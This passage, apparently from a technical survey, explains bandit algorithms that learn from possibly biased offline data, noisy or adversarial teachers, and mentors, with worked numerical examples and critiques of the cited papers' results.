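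A learner that ignores the data loses a few hundred in either world, because it has to pull the worse arm thousands of times to be sure it is worse. Suppose another learner trusts the data and, in world P, almost always pulls arm 2 at most 100 times. It loses only about 5 there. But the average of 100 rewards has a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as the difference between arm 2's means in the two worlds. So in world Q, the learner will also stop pulling arm 2 within 100 pulls in roughly 60% of runs or more. It loses about 5,000 in each of those runs, so its expected loss in world Q is at least about 3,000.

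More old data would not help the learner choose, even if it revealed the old averages exactly, because the old data have the same distribution in both worlds. The argument also works if the old data are a teacher's choices instead of rewards, provided the teacher could have made the same choices in both worlds.

The way out is to give the learner a number $V$ for each arm that limits the difference between the arm's old mean reward and its present one. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, then computes two optimistic estimates. If the learner has pulled an arm $n$ times with an average reward of $\hat R$, and the old data contain $m$ rewards with an average of $\hat X$, the estimates are

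$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n\hat R+m\hat X}{n+m}+\sqrt{\frac{L}{n+m}}+\frac{m}{n+m}V,$$

where $L$ grows slowly with the number of rounds. The last term allows for the largest bias the old data could have. Both estimates are very likely to be at least as high as the true mean, so MIN-UCB can safely use the lower one. It pulls the arm for which this lower estimate is highest.

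Suppose there are two arms, and by round 1,000 one of them has been pulled 100 times and also has 10,000 old rewards. Without the old data, the margin for that arm is about 0.68. With $V=0.1$, the old data reduce it to about 0.17. With $V=1$, they would raise it to 1.06, so MIN-UCB ignores them.

The regret bound shows how much each old reward is worth. For an arm that is worse than the best by Δ, $m$ old rewards replace up to about

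$$m\max\Big\{1-\frac{\omega}{\Delta},0\Big\}^2,\qquad \omega=V+(\text{old mean}-\text{present mean})$$

pulls. Take Δ = 0.2. If the old data are accurate and $V=0.05$, each old reward is worth 0.56 of a pull. If $V=0.2$, perfectly accurate data are worth nothing, because the learner cannot rule out a bias large enough to hide the best arm. Data that make a bad arm look even worse than it is are more useful than accurate data, since they help the learner to drop it. Cheung and Lyu prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no other algorithm with consistently low regret could get much more from the same information.

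### What this means for a Bayesian learner

In informed Thompson sampling, the prior on the teacher limits the teacher's assumed bias, as $V$ does, but less strictly. Assuming λ = 10 means assuming that the teacher's belief about each arm is typically off by 0.1.

The impossibility result is consistent with the Bayesian regret bounds, because those bounds are averages over the prior. A learner that trusts the old data gains a few hundred in world P and loses almost 3,000 more in world Q. Trusting the data is therefore worthwhile on average only if the probability of Q is below roughly one in ten. The learner cannot check that probability within the same problem without making the pulls that trusting the data was meant to avoid. Cheung and Lyu draw the same conclusion about adjusting $V$ from live data. An estimate of competence that reduces exploration therefore has to come from outside the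 current problem, such as from finished problems with the same teacher.

MIN-UCB has no detailed model of the teacher, but it too can fail if its assumption is wrong. It treats errors in the old data larger than a user-set bound $V$ as impossible. Suppose A has a mean reward of 1 and B of 0.8, but 10,000 old rewards for A average 0.5 and the user sets $V=0.2$. MIN-UCB's estimate for A stays below 0.79 for 100,000 rounds, so it tries A once at the start and never again in that time, losing about 20,000 in reward. A Thompson sampler that assumed Gaussian errors with a typical size of 0.1 would treat an error this large as improbable but possible. It would at first try A only about once in 700 rounds, but it would recover after roughly 10,000 rounds.

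### Finding the best arm with biased data

Sometimes the learner only needs to identify the best arm, as in a trial that ends with a recommendation. It then aims to use as few pulls as possible while keeping its chance of error below some level δ. In *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) prove a similar impossibility result for this problem and propose LUCB-H, which also takes as input a limit $V$ on the bias of each arm.

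LUCB-H computes an upper and a lower limit for each arm's mean, with and without the old data, and keeps the tighter limit on each side. It pulls the two arms with the highest upper limits until the lower limit of the first is above the upper limit of the second. The old data is guaranteed to reduce the number of pulls only if ω is less than a quarter of Δ, a stricter condition than MIN-UCB's.

Yang and colleagues tested LUCB-H on five arms, averaging over 1,000 runs. In one group of tests, the best arm had a mean of 0.8 and the others 0.4. When the old data pointed to the wrong arm, LUCB-H needed about as many pulls as the standard method without old data. When the data were "beneficial", it needed far fewer. When they were misleading for only some of the arms, it saved pulls mainly on the other arms.

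The beneficial data were a very favourable case, however. They understated every bad arm by 0.2, exactly the limit given to the algorithm, which makes ω zero. None of the three kinds of data in these tests was accurate. With accurate data and the same limit, ω would be 0.2. This exceeds Δ/4, which is 0.1, so the theorem would guarantee no saving.

### Preferences with false answers

Similar guarantees exist for preferences. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms in each round and learns only which one the rater prefers. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, allow an adversary to reverse up to $C$ of the answers. Apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the preference model, their algorithm's regret is at most of the order of

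$$d\sqrt T+dC,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. It gives less weight to a comparison when it is very uncertain about the pair, because a false answer would then shift its estimates the most. Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches this rate.

With five features and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 500. If the adversary reverses 1% of the answers, the second term is also 500. Over a million rounds at the same rate, the terms are 5,000 and 50,000, so the second term eventually becomes much larger than the first even if the adversary reverses only a small, constant share of the answers.

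This kind of guarantee suits a rater who is occasionally hostile or whose answers are sometimes corrupted. Ordinary slips do not count towards $C$, since the preference model already accounts for them. But if the rater is wrong about which of two arms is better, nearly every comparison of that pair adds to $C$. If the learner keeps comparing those two arms, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the guarantee becomes vacuous.

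### What each approach gives up

A learner without a model of the teacher does not use the information in the teacher's pattern of choices. In the earlier example with five arms, three demonstrations were enough for the informed learner to put 81% of its first choices on one arm. EXP4 would start with equal weights on its advisers regardless of their past choices, and it would need many rounds of its own to tell them apart. A Bayesian learner uses the pattern of choices, but it has no useful protection in worlds that are very improbable under its prior.

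Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how quickly the learner could correct a mistake without it. In the two-world example, misplaced trust in ten demonstrations added about 42 to the regret. If Corral combined a Thompson sampler that trusts the teacher with one that ignores it, its regret bound over 10,000 rounds would be at least $\sqrt{2\cdot 10{,}000\cdot 2}=200$, before constants and logarithms, so the protection could add more regret than it prevents. But when the wrong arm's rewards give no information about the right one, the same misplaced trust adds nearly 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and a learner that doubts its teacher has good reason to use the protection.

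## Choosing which teacher to ask, and when

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a learner who can choose whom to ask should often not choose the most accurate teacher. The errors of a less reliable teacher help show how much better one option is than another, while a teacher who never errs shows only which one is better.

The argument relies on the softmax rule. The formula that gives β from a known gap can be rearranged to give the gap from a known β. If a teacher prefers A to B in a share $P$ of its answers, the gap between A and B is $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ divided by β.

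### When the size of a gap matters

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the best choice depends on how much more one item is worth than another. A system recommends AI conferences to a student who values benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. At ICLR, 80% of the papers are about applications and 20% about theory. At ICML, 20% are about applications and 80% about benchmarks. If application papers are worth 8, ICLR averages 6.6 and ICML 5.6, so ICLR is better. If they are worth 6, the averages are 5.0 and 5.2, so ICML is better. Application papers are the most valuable type in both cases, but the better conference changes when their value crosses 6.33.

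The system can ask professors to compare application papers with benchmark papers. The table shows how often professors with different values of β would prefer the application papers, and how many answers the system needs to tell the two cases apart with at least 95% reliability.

| Professor | Application papers worth 8 | Application papers worth 6 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 50.75% | 50.25% | about 108,000 |
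| β = 0.5 | 82% | 62% | about 60 |
| β = 1.25 | 98% | 78% | about 27 |
| β = 5 | 99.99997% | 99.3% | about 450 |
| β = 50 | practically 100% | practically 100% | about $10^{22}$ |

A less rational teacher can be far more informative, but only within a fairly narrow range of β. Freedman and colleagues use professors with β = 0, 0.01 and 50, and suggest that the one with 0.01 will sometimes be more useful than the one with 50. That is true in principle, but after 1,000 answers from the professor with β = 0.01, the system would still identify the right case only 56% of the time.

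The noisy teacher's advantage also depends on which questions the learner can ask. In this example, teachers can compare only types of paper. If the professor with β = 50 could compare the two conferences directly, the learner could identify the better one from a single answer.

In an ordinary bandit, the teacher does compare the arms themselves and the learner mainly needs their order, so the teacher's accuracy is what counts. In the two-world example, where the gap is always 1, an answer from a teacher with β = 2 gives 0.33 units of information about the best arm, compared with 0.03 for β = 0.5. The careless teacher's answers are equivalent to the careful teacher's with some reversed at random, so they can never be more useful.

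### Asking the teacher who should reduce error most

Barnett and colleagues turn the argument into a rule for choosing teachers. The learner has a belief about the weights that determine each item's reward and receives a random pair of items to ask about. For each teacher, it computes how likely each of the two possible answers is and how far, on average, its updated belief would be from the truth. It then asks the teacher with the lowest expected error, measured as either mean squared error or log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the belief gives to the true weights).

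When the learner has no idea which item is better, or its belief is very broad, a teacher with a high β is best because a reliable answer rules out many possibilities. Once the learner is fairly sure of the order, another reliable answer would tell it little, and a teacher with a lower β is more informative. Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's belief converges to the true weights with enough random questions if every teacher's β is positive and finite.

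They tested the rule on simulated restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they cater to vegans. The learner asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs, choosing among 21 teachers with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The rule led to more accurate beliefs than always asking the most rational teacher, always asking the teacher with β = 1, or choosing at random. As expected, it selected teachers with high β first and moved to those with lower β later.

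The "less rational" teachers in this test were still very good. The weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so a typical gap between restaurants was about 30. With a gap that large, a teacher with β = 0.2 would choose the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. The test measured errors in the estimated weights, and more accurate weights need not lead to better recommendations.

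### What the argument takes for granted

The learner needs an accurate value of β. Suppose application papers are worth 8 and a professor has β = 0.2, but the system assumes 0.5. The professor prefers application papers 65% of the time, which the system interprets as a difference in value of 1.2 instead of 3. It therefore values application papers at 6.2 and recommends ICML, and asking the same professor more questions will only make it more confident in that estimate. Assuming β = 25 when it is really 50 would not cause this error, because the system would use those answers only to rank the papers.

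The errors must also follow the softmax rule. A professor who clicks the wrong button 20% of the time, regardless of the gap in value, chooses application papers 80% of the time in both cases. A system that assumes β = 0.5 would value those papers at about 7.8 and recommend ICLR even when they are worth 6.

If the teacher is misinformed, its errors reveal only the gap it believes exists. The errors also have to be independent. A person who answers the same question 60 times will probably remember the first answer and repeat it, so the learner would need many different pairs that depend on the same few weights, as in the restaurant test. Barnett and colleagues list among the limitations of their work the assumptions that β is known and constant and that there are no systematic biases.

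### When a question costs a turn

Barnett and colleagues' learner does nothing but ask questions. A bandit learner also wants reward, and the time it spends asking is time it could have spent earning. Freedman and colleagues describe this trade-off with the hidden utility bandit, which has three parts:

- a set of items, each with a utility that the learner never sees;
- a set of arms, each of which produces items with unknown probabilities;
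- a set of teachers, each with a known β and a known cost per question.

At each step, the learner either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees the item and receives its utility but isn't told the amount. If it asks a teacher, it gets a comparison of two random items, incurs a penalty for asking, and earns nothing from the arms in that step. Later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones.

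Their method, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), treats this as a planning problem whose hidden state consists of the utilities and the arms' probabilities. Each step works as follows.

1. The learner draws possible worlds from its current beliefs.
2. In those worlds, it simulates sequences of pulls, questions and answers.
3. It estimates the reward after each sequence by assuming that it would from then on pull whichever arm looked best.
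4. It takes the first action that led to the highest average reward, and updates its beliefs with what it observes.

When asking a teacher uses up a turn, a question is worth asking only if the answer could improve later pulls enough to make up for the lost turn. Barnett and colleagues' rule considers only the next answer and has no lost turn to account for. With enough simulations, ATS approaches the best possible decision given the learner's beliefs, but no fixed number of simulations guarantees this.

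Freedman and colleagues also give formulas for how many questions are enough to learn the utilities, but the formulas do not work. The upper limit is zero for a teacher who is always right, and it falls as the required confidence rises. The lower limit is negative when the teacher is 60% accurate and the required confidence is 95%. Both formulas count correct answers, but the conference example shows that the size of a gap comes from the mix of correct and incorrect answers.

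### Results on papers and vaccines

The main test used 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The "naive" baseline learners spent 50, 100 or 200 steps mixing random pulls with questions to the professor with β = 0.01, then committed to the arm that looked best. ATS earned the highest discounted reward and estimated the utilities most accurately. Like the naive learners, it pulled the best arm about twice as often as a learner that pulled arms at random. The naive learners with 100 and 200 exploratory steps found the best arm about as often as ATS, but earned less because they explored more.

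The naive results are hard to reconcile with the printed values of β. A learner with 200 exploratory steps would get about 100 answers. A professor with β = 0.01 correctly ranks even a paper worth 8 above a paper worth 1 only 51.7% of the time, so after 100 answers the learner would still be close to guessing. The professor in the experiment may have been more reliable than the paper states.

ATS did much better when it could choose which professor to ask than when it could choose only when to ask and got a random professor. With random professors, it usually failed to find the best arm. But two out of three answers from randomly chosen professors were nearly worthless, so most of the advantage probably came from avoiding the bad ones. The experiment supports choosing among teachers, but it does not test the claim that a noisier teacher can be the better choice. When Freedman and colleagues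 raised the cost of questions, ATS asked fewer of them, took longer to find the best arm and earned slightly less.

The second application is a simulated vaccine trial in which the teachers are COVID-19 tests and the arms are two vaccines and no vaccine. ATS identified the better vaccine, but a baseline that assigned patients at random and never ran a test earned slightly more reward.

This baseline gains more from using every turn to give a vaccine than from avoiding the price of tests. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it benefited from avoiding the high cost of tests, but the listed costs are too small to explain the result, since even a PCR test costs only 0.31. (The paper says it multiplies dollar prices by 0.05, but the listed values correspond to 0.005.) Random assignment earns 6.1 per step on average, about 20 times the price of a PCR test, while always giving the better vaccine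 earns 7.5. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, as in the conference experiments, a learner that starts with about 20 PCR tests and then always gives the better vaccine only breaks even with random assignment.

ATS therefore earned less of the reward that the hidden utility bandit is meant to maximise than a learner that learned nothing. It did better at the trial's other aim, finding the best vaccine, but the reward does not include that aim. A learner that must make a recommendation at the end needs to be judged by a measure such as simple regret, which PSPL uses.

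### Learning from oneself or from the teacher

Jarne Ornia and colleagues study a choice that costs no reward, because their learner keeps whatever its own pull earns and decides only whether to process that result or the teacher's, which again comes without its arm. Their rule is to process whichever result should reveal more about the best arm. For the teacher's result $Y^e$, the expected information is

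$$I(A^*;Y^e)=\sum_a P(A^*=a)\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y^e\mid A^*=a)\,\big\|\,P(Y^e)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The terms compare the results the learner would expect from the teacher if arm $a$ were best with those it expects overall. The learner calculates the same quantity for its own result, averaged over the arms that Thompson sampling might choose.

Suppose that in world 1, arm A succeeds 90% of the time and B 50%, while in world 2, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 60%. A perfect teacher picks A in world 1 and B in world 2. The table shows how the learner's beliefs affect which source is more informative.

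| Learner's probability for world 1 | Information from the teacher's result | Information from its own result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| 90% | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 0.005 |

A learner that considers world 1 more likely mostly pulls arm A, whose success rate differs greatly between the worlds, so the learner's own results help it identify which world it is in. A learner that considers world 2 more likely should watch the teacher, because it mostly pulls arm B, whose success rate is nearly the same in both worlds.

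The rule uses expected information because the learner has to choose before seeing either result. Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that looking at both results and keeping the one that leaves the learner more certain would make the choice much noisier. It would also tend to discard surprising results, the ones that could correct a wrong belief.

### When a perfect teacher's results are worthless

In the original two-world example, the best arm has a mean reward of 1 in both worlds, so a perfect teacher's rewards look the same whether A or B is best. Their expected information is zero, compared with about 0.11 for the learner's own first reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that if the best arm gives the same distribution of results in every possible world, the teacher's results never change the learner's beliefs. If the learner saw which arm the teacher chose, it would identify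 the best arm at once, even without seeing the reward.

In their experiments with 500 such symmetric worlds, a learner that followed the rule consistently chose its own results. When the distributions differed at random between worlds, the rule lowered regret after 2,000 rounds by 12% and 8% compared with two learners that each used only one of the two sources.

In a third set of worlds, the rule cut regret after 500 rounds by 99% compared with ordinary Thompson sampling. The best arm in the real world always gave a reward of 2, while every other arm gave rewards spread almost evenly over 101 values. Each reward of 2 from the teacher therefore multiplies the odds of the real world against any other by about 101, and two such rewards raise its probability from 0.2% to about 95%. The rule can gain this much when a teacher's results almost identify the real world, but the gains of about 10%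 are a better guide to less extreme problems.

### Adding doubt about the teacher

These calculations assume a perfect teacher. Suppose the teacher in the 90% and 60% example picks the best arm half the time and a random arm otherwise. With even odds on the two worlds, the information in its results falls to 0.030, below the 0.053 from the learner's own results. A learner that believes the teacher is perfect puts the teacher's value at 0.063, so it relies on the teacher when its own results would be more informative, and then misinterprets the teacher's results.

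Jarne Ornia and colleagues guard against this by giving the learner a joint belief about the world and the teacher's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the teacher picks each arm. A result from the teacher is then evidence about both. With this joint belief, one learner in their 20-arm experiment came to rely on its own results when the teacher was half-random. In symmetric worlds, all the learners did about equally well because the trusting learner also ignored the teacher.

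The protection has a drawback that this experiment could not show. The method starts by treating the teacher's policy as independent of which world is real. With no reason to favour any arm, the learner then expects the teacher to pick each one equally often, including the bad ones. In the example, it would value the results of even a perfect teacher at 0.012 instead of 0.063, so it would process its own results instead. As long as it does that, it gets no evidence that the teacher is good. A learner with a belief about β would avoid this problem, because under the softmax rule a competent teacher favours A in world 1 and B in world 2.

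The method also assumes that the teacher's policy never changes, which rules out a teacher who is still learning, and that the teacher does not fabricate its results.

### Choosing teachers by past reward

A simpler approach is to ask the teacher whose advice has earned the highest total reward so far. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) tested this in a grid world, where an agent moves from square to square towards a goal. The five teachers had trained on the same goal with different rewards. Surprisingly, the learner chose the "conservative" teacher, who had trained with a reward of only 5 for reaching the goal, 93.16% of the time, and the teacher who had trained with a reward of 100 just 1.49% of the time.

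Mesto and Cruz interpret this as an emergent preference for safety. They argue that early failures count against teachers with large penalties per step, so the most cautious teacher builds up a lead. Their reward settings do not fit this explanation well. The favoured teacher had a penalty of 0.05 per step, but another had a smaller penalty of 0.01 and a larger reward of 10 for reaching the goal. That teacher and two others together got only 5.35% of the choices.

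The favoured teacher isn't clearly conservative either. Its rewards, 5 for the goal and −0.05 per step, are half those of the "balanced" teacher. Halving every reward doesn't change which route is best, so the same route was best for both teachers unless their penalties for running out of time differed by some other ratio. The overall scale of a teacher's training rewards is arbitrary and doesn't indicate its competence.

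The selection rule is a likelier cause of such a lopsided result, because a teacher's total grows only when the learner asks that teacher. Suppose one teacher's advice earns 1 each time and another's would earn 2. If the learner starts with the first teacher, the totals are 1 and 0, and the learner never tries the second. This explains why the learner would settle on one teacher, but not why it nearly always settled on the same one. A UCB algorithm that treated the teachers as arms would avoid this problem.

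### When a mistake cannot be undone

With every method so far, the learner can recover from a bad choice, though it loses some reward. But some choices are irreversible. If one of two unknown actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, exploration can't help, because after trying one action the learner can't go back and try the other.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the learner can ask a mentor for help. It needs a way to measure how similar two situations are, and it assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In each situation, the learner first works out what it would do by itself. It takes that action if the mentor has chosen it before in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does.

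The learner never sees a reward, and its regret is the mentor's expected reward minus its own, with each starting from the same place. Over $T$ steps in situations described by $n$ numbers, both this regret and the number of questions grow at most like

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to logarithms and constants. Both therefore shrink relative to $T$, so the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient. But the improvement is slow when $n$ is large. Over a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions for $n=1$ and 530,000 for $n=10$. The method also needs to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

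The guarantee holds even if the mentor is not optimal, but only because regret is measured against the mentor's own performance, however poor that is. A learner that follows the mentor into disaster therefore has no regret. The model also excludes random mistakes, since the mentor always does the same thing in the same situation.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead compares the learner with the best possible policy, which requires assuming that the teacher never does irreparable damage and that it takes the best action with at least some small probability. The teacher can otherwise be poor. In a bandit, where no single choice does irreparable damage, a teacher who picks arms at random would meet both conditions.

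Kosoy's learner applies a form of Thompson sampling to a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the teacher. Before acting, it checks whether the teacher might take the same action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action must be safe, because the teacher never does anything fatal. If not, the learner lets the teacher decide and learns from what happens. Over a planning horizon of $h$ steps, total regret grows at most like $h^{3/4}$ and the number of requests to the teacher at most like $h^{1/4}$, ignoring factors that depend on the hypotheses and the teacher. For a horizon of a million steps, those rates alone would give a total regret of about 32,000 and about 32 requests.

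The small number of requests depends on the list including the right hypothesis about the teacher. If the real teacher would never take a certain fatal action, but might take it under every hypothesis on the list, the learner could take that action without asking.

Without a mentor, the learner may still be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) proves that an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret in the worst case. Cautious learning can succeed when situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, although the regret bound is useful only if each situation can be described by a few numbers. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.
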